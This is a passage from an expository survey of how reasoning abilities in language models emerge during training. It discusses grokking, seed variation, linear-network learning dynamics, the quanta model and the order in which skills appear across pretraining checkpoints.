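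But a Brier score can improve when a model has learned nothing about which answers are right. On questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that is always certain of "A" has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it instead gives each option a probability of 0.25, its score falls to 0.75. Its error has halved because it became less confident, but it still picks the right answer no more often than chance.

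Du, Zeng and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted performance on 12 tests against pretraining loss, using checkpoints from three of the models, saved about every 43 billion tokens. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same, so size mattered mainly through its effect on loss.

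On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. These four were MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), a similar Chinese exam, and school maths problems in English and Chinese. For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option. This measure is continuous, but the threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it was still no better than the 0.75 that a model gets by giving all four options equal probability.

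Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in three multiple-choice tasks. As models grew, their probabilities became less extreme, and loss fell on both right and wrong answers. The two losses diverged only at the model size where accuracy rose. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes Du and colleagues as moving the debate from whether a score is continuous to how it compares with a suitable baseline. That shift seems right, because a smooth improvement counts as partial competence only if the model is getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

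However, scores climbed gradually as the loss fell below the threshold, so the threshold is not evidence of a sudden jump. Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss, so an ability that starts late and grows slowly can meet their definition. Their graphs also plot scores against loss rather than time. Loss usually falls quickly at first and slowly later, so a bend that looks sharp on these graphs may cover a long stretch of training.

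The evidence on reasoning has a further gap, because they applied the continuous scores only to the two exams, which demand broad knowledge, and not to the maths problems. They also warn that losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different text, so 2.2 is not a general threshold.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have observed sharp transitions within single training runs, both in continuous scores and in the loss on individual examples. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. Because these measures are continuous, the result shows that sudden changes can occur without a pass/fail threshold. But they measure the form of a model's language, so they provide little evidence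 about its reasoning.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

Training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so two runs with different seeds produce different models. Most studies of model size train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models on addition, with 200 seeds at each size. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits.

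At many sizes, some runs could add the longer numbers and others largely failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size.

Suppose that successful training runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, and that the share of successful runs rises from 20% to 50% to 80% across three model sizes. The average score then climbs steadily, from 22% to 47.5% to 73%, although no individual model scores close to the average. Someone who trained only one model at each size might see 5%, 5% and 90%, and conclude that the largest model had crossed a threshold.

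With some seeds, accuracy rose almost in a straight line as model size increased, even though the most common result jumped. Successful runs first appeared suddenly, at three layers in one experiment and at two attention heads per layer in another, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. The smallest size at which a model can learn something may therefore be well below the size at which it usually does.

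Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous score, the largest loss on any token in the answer, and still found two clusters, so the clusters did not come from exact-match scoring.

Another of their experiments looked more directly at which rule a model has learned. They trained small models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model can do this by moving either the main auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary. These rules give the same result on simple sentences, but on "The unicorn that can sing does move", only moving the main auxiliary gives correct English. All the question examples in training fitted both rules, much as Kripke's sums fitted both plus and quus, though other sentences in the data favoured one rule or the other. On test sentences where the rules gave different results, most of the six-layer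 models scored 100% and some scored 0%, although they had the same architecture and training data. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently.

Zhao and colleagues also studied MMLU, using a model with 500 million weights. They reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the retrained models formed two clusters, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the clusters differed mainly in whether the models had learned to answer in the required format. A jump from one cluster to the other would therefore reveal little about reasoning.

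This study plots its results against model size and the mixture of training data, so they show that finished models can differ sharply, but not whether any one model changed sharply during training. Zhao and colleagues describe each model as firmly knowing or not knowing a concept, which fits the six-layer models better than the three-layer ones.

### Checks for a claim about learning

A claim that a model learned modus ponens gradually, or suddenly, should rest on a continuous score that compares right answers with wrong ones. A simple choice is the logarithm of the ratio between the right answer's probability and the wrong answer's. If an early checkpoint gives the right answer, "yes", a probability of 0.02 and "no" 0.01, and a later one gives them 0.6 and 0.3, the later model has learned to reply with "yes" or "no", but the score has not changed because the ratio is still 2 to 1. The test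 also needs enough questions to distinguish weak performance from none.

Researchers should score each skill separately. A model might start at 50% on both modus ponens and affirming the consequent, then learn to say "yes" whenever it sees a conditional. Its score on the valid arguments would rise to 90% and its score on the fallacies would fall to 10%, so the average would remain 50%. When it later learned to reject the fallacies, the average would rise sharply, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns more generally that pooling easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold. It also recommends varying the prompts and removing worked examples, since a model may have learned to infer the task from them.

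Averaging over many tasks can hide jumps, just as it can with loss. An average may also change because of something other than reasoning. When Wei and colleagues divided MMLU by subject, the gains from the second-largest model to the largest were greatest in the humanities and social sciences and smallest in science and mathematics.

Checkpoints have to be close enough together to show the shape of a change. If they are 43 billion tokens apart, an improvement that takes 5 billion tokens can look the same as one that takes 40 billion. Researchers also need to train with several seeds and plot each run separately. If five runs jump at training steps 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000, their average climbs steadily even though each run improved suddenly. Using several seeds is the hardest check to carry out on large models. Zhao and colleagues used small models and partly reset ones because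 training many large models from scratch costs too much.

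## How small training steps can produce abrupt change

Gradient descent moves each weight only slightly at each step, but a network's abilities don't necessarily improve gradually. Even in a very simple network, the output can barely change for a long time and then change quickly, though the learning rule stays the same throughout training.

### An equation without stages

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how learning proceeds in a network with two layers of weights, whose units only multiply and add. Such a network could learn to predict the properties of living things, such as the canary, salmon, oak and rose used as examples in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), by the same three researchers. The network has to learn a broad distinction between animals and plants, and finer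 ones between birds and fish and between trees and flowers.

Each distinction has its own path through the network. A weight a leads from the input to the middle layer, and a weight b leads from there to the output. The strength of the whole path is u = a × b. Training pushes u towards a target s, which is larger for distinctions that explain more of the data. The error is ½(s − ab)², so gradient descent changes a in proportion to b(s − ab), and b in proportion to a(s − ab). If a and b are equal, which is a reasonable approximation when both start small, these two changes combine into

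τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Here t is training time, du/dt is how fast the strength grows, and τ is a constant that is larger for smaller training steps. The factor (s − u) is the amount still to learn. The factor u appears because each weight acts on the output only through the other. While both weights are close to zero, changing one barely affects the output, so gradient descent hardly changes either.

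Growth is therefore slow at first, fastest when u reaches half of s, and slow again near the end, which gives an S-shaped curve. Solving the equation gives the time u takes to grow from a starting strength u₀:

t = (τ / 2s) × ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

At half strength, u = s/2 and the formula reduces to (τ / 2s) × ln[(s − u₀) / u₀]. With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, a distinction with s = 4 reaches half strength at time ln(3,999) / 8, or about 1.04, while one with s = 1 reaches it at ln(999) / 2, or about 3.45.

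| Distinction | 10% of full strength | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (s = 4) | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| Weak (s = 1) | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |

Someone watching the output would see the network learn to tell animals from plants, stop improving for a while, and then learn to tell birds from fish. The network would seem to learn in stages, although the equation has none. During the apparent pause, between times 1.31 and 2.35, the weaker bird-fish distinction grows sevenfold, from about 0.014 to 0.1, but is still too small to affect the output much.

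Smaller starting weights make the contrast greater. If u₀ is 0.000001, the weak distinction reaches half strength at 6.91 instead of 3.45, but it still takes 2.2 units of time to go from 10% to 90%. The rise looks more sudden only because the wait before it is longer. The 2018 paper shows that the transition can take up as small a share of training as one likes, and calls it arbitrarily sharp in this sense.

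A network with one layer of weights has no product of weights, so its equation is τ dw/dt = s − w, and it learns fastest at the start. The strong and weak distinctions both reach half their final strength at about 0.69τ. The stages therefore come from stacked layers, which nearly all modern networks have.

The two-layer network also makes temporary mistakes. Once it has learned what animals have in common but not yet how birds differ from fish, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises, then later falls. Saxe and colleagues prove that a one-layer network never makes such temporary mistakes. A rise in one kind of error can therefore be a side effect of progress, as may happen when a model first learns to draw conclusions from conditionals and starts to accept more fallacies.

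These exact results hold only for networks that compute weighted sums, with uncorrelated inputs and distinctions that do not interfere with each other. In the 2013 paper, simulations that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely. One network with nonlinear units did too, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this match probably depends on the problem. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) provides weak support from more realistic networks. In several small networks, including a language model with 70 million weights, a few patterns of coordinated weight change accounted for much of the change in output. But Honarvar extracted these patterns from finished training runs, and the analysis does not show that they grow along S-shaped curves.

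### Generalising long after memorising

In grokking, the best-studied case of a late change, a network generalises to unseen cases long after it has fitted its training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks had to fill in gaps in tables of operations such as addition on a clock face. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn about a number only from the equations that contained it.

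In the most striking example in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets", a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. It was almost perfect on the training half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to become almost perfect. Someone who stopped the run at step 10,000 might have concluded that the network could only memorise.

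The rise looks abrupt on the published graph partly because the time axis is logarithmic. It took hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than memorising did. The example is therefore better evidence that generalisation can be late than that it can be sudden.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When networks trained on 25–30% of the equations in a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, removing a further 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, accuracy on the training and test equations rose more or less together. Longer training did not always help. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the allowed number of steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

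### A circuit that forms before the score rises

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, then identified the method it had learned.

The method treats numbers as rotations. To add 9 and 5 on an ordinary clock, one can turn the hand by nine hours and then by five more, and it ends at 2. To check a candidate answer, one can turn the hand back by that amount and see whether it returns to 12. The network does something equivalent at five different speeds of rotation, called frequencies. For the sum a + b, it gives each candidate answer c a score built mainly from

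cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, a wrong answer would often score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at k = 35 it scores −0.99. Only the right answer gets the maximum at all five frequencies, so it has the highest total. Like the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found, each frequency is a crude guide on its own, but the five together give the right answer for every pair of numbers in the table.

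Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else improved it slightly.

They then went back to earlier points in training with two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a jump and are causally connected to it. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it shows how well the circuit could do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after the researchers remove those frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit. Training passed through three phases, measured here in epochs, or passes through the training data:

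| Phase | Epochs | Loss on training sums | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit was forming for 8,000 epochs while the ordinary scores barely moved. Nanda and colleagues attribute this largely to weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Memorising answers takes larger weights than computing them with the circuit, so the network shifts from memory to the circuit. Accuracy on unseen sums jumps once the circuit can handle the task, while weight decay is removing the remaining memorised answers.

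Here the circuit formed slowly and the score jumped, the opposite of the invented model with the "yes" habit, whose circuit formed in a narrow window while its score rose steadily. A sharp learning curve is therefore poor evidence that a mechanism appeared suddenly. The circuit's growth wasn't perfectly even, since the restricted loss changes course at about the time grokking begins.

The progress measures work only in hindsight, because researchers have to know the finished circuit before they can look for it in earlier checkpoints. A developer halfway through a training run would not know which five frequencies to track. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes starting from the finished circuit as the usual way to derive such measures, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot predict when a jump will come.

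The role of weight decay is also less clear than this account suggests. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (methods that discourage needlessly complex solutions). But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step example. They found that random noise in training also helped networks generalise, so noise may have taken the place of weight decay there.

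In a related account, Varma and colleagues describe grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this account correctly predicted two new effects. In ungrokking, a network that generalises goes back to memorising. In semi-grokking, a network generalises late but does not reach full accuracy. A network can therefore lose a general ability, or acquire it only partly, even on a task with one exact rule.

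Grokking also occurs outside reasoning tasks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in image, language and molecule tasks, and also eliminated it in arithmetic tasks like those of Power and colleagues. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, a standard method for fitting a straight line or plane to data. Since even linear regression can generalise late, late generalisation alone is no reason to credit a network with sudden insight.

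### Joining and comparing facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to drawing conclusions than filling in an arithmetic table is. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on made-up facts, so they knew exactly what each model had seen.

One task was composition, which joins two facts. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", it follows that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The model had to give the year immediately, without writing "Michelle" first. The main experiment used 2,000 entities, with 20 random facts about each. The training data contained all these basic facts and many conclusions that combined two of them. For 5% of the basic facts, Wang and colleagues left out all such conclusions, so the model saw those facts only on their own.

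The model fitted its training data by about step 14,000. Until then, it had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations during training. It became almost perfect on these after about 50 times as many steps. It never succeeded on combinations of facts that had appeared in training only on their own, even after 2 million steps.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues swapped parts of the model's internal activity between questions, as Nikankin and colleagues did with sums. In the finished model, the lower layers look up the first fact and pass on the linking entity, Michelle. The upper layers then use Michelle to look up the second fact. When the model had just fitted its training data, the middle of the network already represented Michelle, but this had little effect on the answer. The model was probably recalling the answer whole from memory.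 The connection from Michelle to the answer gradually strengthened over the rest of training.

Wang and colleagues explain the change by counting what each method has to store. Suppose the training data contains N basic facts and 7.2 conclusions for each, roughly the ratio in their main experiment. Memorising everything means storing 8.2N items. The general method needs at most two copies of the basic facts, one in the lower layers and one in the upper, or 2N items. Weight decay favours the method that stores less. If this explanation is right, the model should generalise sooner when the data contains more conclusions per fact, and it did. With 18 conclusions per fact, it reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Increasing the amount of data without changing the ratio made little difference.

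The need for two copies also explains the failure. Training favors storing a fact in the upper layers only if that fact serves as the second step of some conclusion. The facts that appeared on their own never served as a second step, so the model could not retrieve them in its upper layers. When Wang and colleagues made the layers share weights, the model did better on these facts.

The second task was comparison, such as working out from two people's ages which is older. The model again learned late, but this time it also succeeded with facts it had seen only on their own. It looks up both ages in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. In a harder version, the model never saw some entities' values and had to work out how they compared from their relations to other entities. It answered 99.3% of these questions correctly and had inferred most of the missing values internally.

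The same kind of network learned to compare any facts it knew, but to compose only facts that had already appeared in conclusions. The composition model answered questions it had never seen, so it was not just memorising. But its ability depended on whether a fact had been part of a conclusion before, which is irrelevant to the rule for joining facts. If competence requires success with new content, the comparison model has a much better claim to it.

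*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work on reasoning without written steps. Ye and colleagues again found fast memorisation followed by late generalisation, and the second reasoning step was still the weak point for unfamiliar combinations. Other studies found that the amount of data a model needs grows exponentially with the number of steps, though training on gradually harder examples reduces that amount. They also found that a model with too few layers can't complete a long chain internally. Writing out the steps eases the limit set by the number of layers, because the model can use its earlier output in later computation.

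Pan and colleagues conclude that language models often acquire multi-step reasoning suddenly rather than gradually, and cite Wang and colleagues in support. This goes beyond what Wang and colleagues found. Accuracy on new combinations kept improving over hundreds of thousands of training steps, and the circuit formed gradually. Their results show that the ability came late and resulted from a change in how the model solved the task, but not that the change was sudden.

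### Many small jumps and one smooth loss

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation of how a language model's loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly. It hypothesizes that knowledge and skills come in discrete units, called quanta, which a network either has or lacks, and that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first.

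Suppose that every skill, once learned, removes the same amount of error from each token that requires it. Suppose also that the k-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k². After the network has learned the first n skills, the error it could still remove is proportional to

1/(n + 1)² + 1/(n + 2)² + 1/(n + 3)² + … ≈ 1/n

A network with 100 skills therefore has about a tenth as much removable error as one with 10. This is a power law, the same kind of smooth curve researchers find when they plot loss against model size or data. Learning the 101st skill removes only about 1% of the remaining error, so it would barely change the total error, even though the model's predictions would change abruptly on the tokens that require that skill.

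Michaud and colleagues confirmed the theory's prediction on artificial tasks built from separate skills. For language models, they automatically grouped a model's predictions into skills according to how each prediction would change the model's weights. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed the power law the theory requires, though they call this finding tentative. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to models that train repeatedly on the same text, and argues that repetition can't supply rare skills that the text doesn't contain.

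A smooth loss curve does not confirm the hypothesis, however, because many gradual improvements would also add up to one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the quanta model predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. This is a serious weakness in the model as an explanation of how a single network learns over time. The circuit for modular addition also took thousands of epochs to form, so a skill that counts as either present or absent at the end of training may have been partly formed for a long time.

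Skills may also depend on one another. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on an artificial language. It had a grammar and rules about which properties each thing can have, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The models had to produce valid sentences, unscramble others, and build sentences from given words. Once a model had learned the language's general rules, its performance on the narrower tasks suddenly began to improve.

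Lubana and colleagues compare this abrupt change to percolation, in which separate points become connected as someone adds random links between them. At first the links form only small clusters. Near a critical number of links, most points quickly join into one large cluster, even though each link is a small addition. Their model predicted how the timing of the improvement would shift when they changed the structure of the language.

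Holism predicts that related standards improve together. Percolation is one way this could happen abruptly, even if a learner acquires the connections between standards one by one. But the tasks in this experiment were about well-formed sentences, and a similar result would follow for standards of inference such as modus ponens only if they share structure in the same way.

### From toy tasks to varied text

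Most grokking experiments repeat their training data far more often than language model pretraining does. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same few thousand sums 40,000 times. A large language model typically sees most of its training text only once or a few times, so it has much less opportunity to memorise everything first and generalise later.

Jumps don't require this repetition. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the delay between fitting the training sums and generalising disappeared, but training and test loss still fell sharply after a number of epochs. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models saw each example only once and at first did badly on both training and test problems. They gradually built internal features that had no effect on the score, then suddenly mastered the whole task. A long plateau in the score can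 therefore hide progress even when the model has no memorised answers to remove.

The content of the data also matters. A table for modular addition follows one exact rule, whereas ordinary text contains errors, exceptions and many ways to guess the next word. Pan and colleagues report that natural text often contains too few combined facts to produce the change that Wang and colleagues observed, although adding artificial conclusions can make up the shortfall. Text also lets models take shortcuts. In one study that Pan and colleagues describe, performance on two-step questions fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed cases that a model could answer from a direct association between the first and last items.

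A toy network also usually has one task and one main circuit, so Nanda and colleagues could analyze theirs by hand. They note that larger models use more and bigger circuits, and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on one task. In a large model, several circuits may contribute to the same answer and form at different times. Pan and colleagues likewise report that different domains develop at different times in large-scale pretraining.

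The toy results therefore show that small training steps don't guarantee smooth learning curves, but they don't show what shape any particular curve will have in a large model. For modus ponens, the shape would depend on how the model builds the ability. If one general circuit handles every subject, accuracy might rise sharply on all of them together. If the model first learns separate rules for weather, food and family relations, each rule could appear abruptly but at a different time, so average accuracy would rise gradually.

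## What pretraining checkpoints show

To find out when a language model acquired an ability, researchers can run the same test on every saved checkpoint and note the first one that passes. For a pass mark θ, the emergence time of a task is

t* = the earliest checkpoint at which accuracy on the task exceeds θ

Doing this for many tasks shows the order in which a model learns them, and repeating it for several models shows whether they share that order. The order helps show whether reasoning emerges gradually, because an ability that always follows certain simpler ones may be built from them. If so, its appearance would be the last part of a longer development, even if its own learning curve rises steeply.

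### An order that models share

Liu and colleagues tested ten open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They took about 20 checkpoints from each, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. Two of the models, Amber and Crystal, are the same size, but Crystal's training data contained much more computer code.

The test had 91 tasks. The 53 simple ones included copying a string such as "gTpigTHK", turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital and finding a number in a short passage. The other 38 were composite, and most chained simple operations, as in turning "run" into "RUNNING". An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected one exactly.

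To compare two models, Liu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. If there are n tasks without ties, and d is the difference between a task's positions in the two orders, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. If one model learns five tasks in the order A, B, C, D, E and another in the order A, C, B, E, D, four tasks differ by one place each. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

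With a pass mark of 80%, the correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. The correlation between Amber and Crystal was 0.87, although they were trained on different text. Correlations were sometimes higher between models from different families than between models from the same family. The correlation was 0.88 for Amber and the smallest OLMo 2 model, but 0.72 for the smallest and largest OLMo 2 models.

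Copying came first, followed by many simple operations on letters, finding facts in a passage, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Logical operations and simple world knowledge came next. Multi-step arithmetic, such as "Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4", and more complex reasoning came later.

The place of logic in this order is less certain than the overall correlation suggests. The tasks on "not", "and" and "if" have only 12 questions each, so a model that guesses has about a one-in-fifty chance of passing 80%. Each model had about 20 chances, so if its guesses at different checkpoints were independent, it would pass at least once about a third of the time. When Liu and colleagues required a model to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row, the average correlation across all tasks was still 0.79. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the general agreement, but they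 could still have made an individual logic task seem to be learned earlier than it was.

### Where to set the pass mark

Agreement between the models depends heavily on how emergence is defined. Liu and colleagues compared fixed and relative pass marks on nine of the models. Under a relative pass mark, a task counts as learned once a model reaches a given fraction of its best score on that task.

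| A task counts as learned when accuracy reaches | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Agreement between the two larger OLMo 2 models fell from 0.87 with a fixed mark of 50% to 0.56 when the mark was half of a model's best score. One suggested explanation is that relative marks mislead because a weak model can reach them without any real competence. A model whose best score on translation is 10% would count as having learned to translate when it got 5% right. This is a fair objection to relative marks, but it doesn't fully explain the drop. The three Pythia models, which are older and had less training, still agreed well under the relative mark, at 0.75 to 0.87.

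Another explanation is that a fixed mark can make differences in difficulty look like differences in timing. Suppose a model's scores on two tasks rise in straight lines over a trillion tokens, one from 0 to 100% and the other from 0 to 85%. The first passes 80% after 800 billion tokens and the second after about 940 billion, so the first seems to emerge earlier, even though the model began learning both at the same time and reached half of its best score on each at 500 billion tokens. With many such tasks, every model would reach a fixed mark on them in the same order, but the order in which it reached half of its best score on each would be mostly noise.

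Tasks that a model never learns can also inflate the agreement, because Liu and colleagues placed them all together at the end of the order. Suppose two models fail to learn the same 30 tasks out of 100 and learn the other 70 in unrelated orders. Their correlation would still be about 0.65 because they failed at the same tasks. Relative marks mostly remove this effect, since a model with any success at a task eventually reaches half of its best score. A correlation over only the tasks that both models learned would show how much of the agreement comes from timing.

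The results therefore support the modest claim that different models learn to do the same easy things before the same hard things. They give much weaker support to the idea that models learn skills one at a time, finishing each before starting the next.

### Parts before wholes

Liu and colleagues also predicted that a composite task would emerge no earlier than the simple tasks it combines. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its parts, which they call a weak inversion, and in three it emerged before both, a strong inversion. If the order of a composite and its two parts were random, with no ties, each outcome would occur in about a third of cases, or roughly 25 of the 76. The prediction clearly does better than chance, but it has many exceptions.

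All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter, which may be due to the design of the test. The example for the simple task asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", whereas the composite tasks start from a single word. A single word could be easier for a model to handle, even if the model has to translate it first. Liu and colleagues stress that the links between tasks are part of their design, and that a model might not divide up the work in the same way.

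Even a perfect record would not show why the composites came later. If a model gets each of two operations right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 72% of the time. Each operation has then passed an 80% threshold, but the composite won't pass until the operations improve further. The delay therefore doesn't mean that the model had to learn a separate skill of combining them.

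Some evidence from inside the models suggests that combining simple tasks is partly a skill of its own. For each task, Liu and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity just before it answered, which gave one point per task. They then predicted a composite task's learning curve from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose points were closer. On average, the predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation in the actual curves, depending on the model. The predictions were worse when they used only the simple tasks, so the curves of other composite tasks contained information that the simple tasks' curves lacked. For the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights, the average error grew from about 7 percentage points to 21.

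Some of the composites are very similar, however. For example, two differ only in whether the translated word is written in capitals or lowercase, so it isn't surprising that one curve helps to predict the other. The method also can't forecast an ability that a model hasn't yet shown, because the averages use only questions that the model answered correctly.

Holism predicts that related standards of inference will improve together. The finding that tasks with similar internal activity have similar learning curves fits this prediction, but most of these tasks involve spelling, word forms and translation. A closer test would compare learning curves for applying modus ponens, rejecting affirming the consequent, and noticing a contradiction between accepted premises and a denied conclusion.

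### School mathematics

Schools have long taught mathematical skills in an order that nobody devised for language models. Shubhra Mishra, Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman used that order to build MathCAMPS, a set of new problems covering 44 kindergarten to eighth-grade skills from the Common Core, a school curriculum used in much of the United States.

Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) reports tests on checkpoints of OLMo, Ai2's own model. Each prompt included two solved problems to show the answer format, so a rise in the score is less likely to reflect only learning the format. The skills tended to appear in the order schools teach them, with simple arithmetic before algebra, although the training text was in a jumbled order.

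The training text was jumbled, so its order can't explain why the model learned easy mathematics first. There are at least two other possible explanations. Algebra may depend on arithmetic for a network, as it does for a child. Or simple sums may just be more common in the training text, in which case the model would learn them first even if algebra didn't depend on them. The second explanation is close to the quanta hypothesis, that networks learn the most frequently used skills first. Researchers could test the two explanations by training models on text in which algebra is as common as arithmetic and seeing whether they still learn arithmetic first.

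Passing a test for a skill also didn't guarantee a firm grasp of it. Mishra and colleagues added follow-up questions, such as changing one number in a problem and asking for the new answer. Even strong models sometimes got these wrong after solving the original. So a checkpoint at which a skill "appears" may be one at which the model can solve typical problems but still makes mistakes when someone alters them. If range and robustness are parts of competence, accuracy on the follow-up questions is worth plotting separately over training. Mishra and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, a short later stage of training that teaches a model to follow directions, improved some mathematical skills and made others worse.

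### Changes too quick for the checkpoints

None of these orders shows how sharp each transition was. Liu and colleagues say their checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, though 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart. Either spacing is too wide to show the shape of a rapid change.

The best-known sudden change in pretraining, the formation of induction heads, would fit inside such a gap. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied these attention heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and the word "Ms" appears again, an induction head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Ms" and makes "Okafor" more likely. The mechanism needs two layers. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head attends to tokens marked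 with the current one.

Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form early in training, over a few billion tokens. In the same period, the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and a small bump appears in the loss curve. Models with only one layer, which can't form the circuit, don't show this change. When the researchers altered the architecture to make the circuit easier to form, the improvement came earlier. In small models, disabling the heads also weakened the ability. For larger models, the evidence was mainly that the heads formed at the same time as the ability improved.

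Induction heads are probably part of the reason that copying comes first in Liu and colleagues' order. They also work on strings that a model has never seen, so they are a general procedure that arises quickly during ordinary pretraining. Copying a pattern is very different from judging whether premises support a conclusion, but the two can produce the same answer. Given the text "If it rains, the ground gets wet. It rains, so", a head that finds the earlier "rains" and copies what followed will help the model to write "the ground gets wet", which is the conclusion modus ponens requires. With the clauses in the other order, as in "The ground gets wet if it rains. The ground gets wet, so", the same copying leads to "it rains", which is affirming the consequent. An early rise in performance on conditional questions could therefore come from copying, and a tester would need to use both word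 orders to check.

The bump that Olsson and colleagues saw is unusual, because most changes are not visible in the loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that sudden improvements are common throughout training, but that averaging the loss into a single number hides them. Their method divides the change in loss on each example according to the directions in which the weights are moving, then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways at similar times. In arithmetic and language tasks, the groups corresponded to recognisable skills, and some of these skills improved abruptly while the overall loss fell smoothly.

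This approach groups examples by how they improve during training, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand what a skill is, as they would when writing a test. But examples that improve together may just as easily share a topic or a phrase as a rule of inference, and researchers still have to look at them and decide what they have in common. The finding makes smooth loss even weaker evidence for gradual learning, but it doesn't show that modus ponens is one of the abilities learned suddenly.

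### Changing the training

Checkpoints show only the order and timing of changes. Researchers have to alter the training to learn what causes those changes. Liu and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues that did this for separate skills, drawing a link from one skill to another if training on the first reduced the data a model needed to learn the second. Such a link is better evidence that the second skill depends on the first than the fact that the first usually appears earlier.

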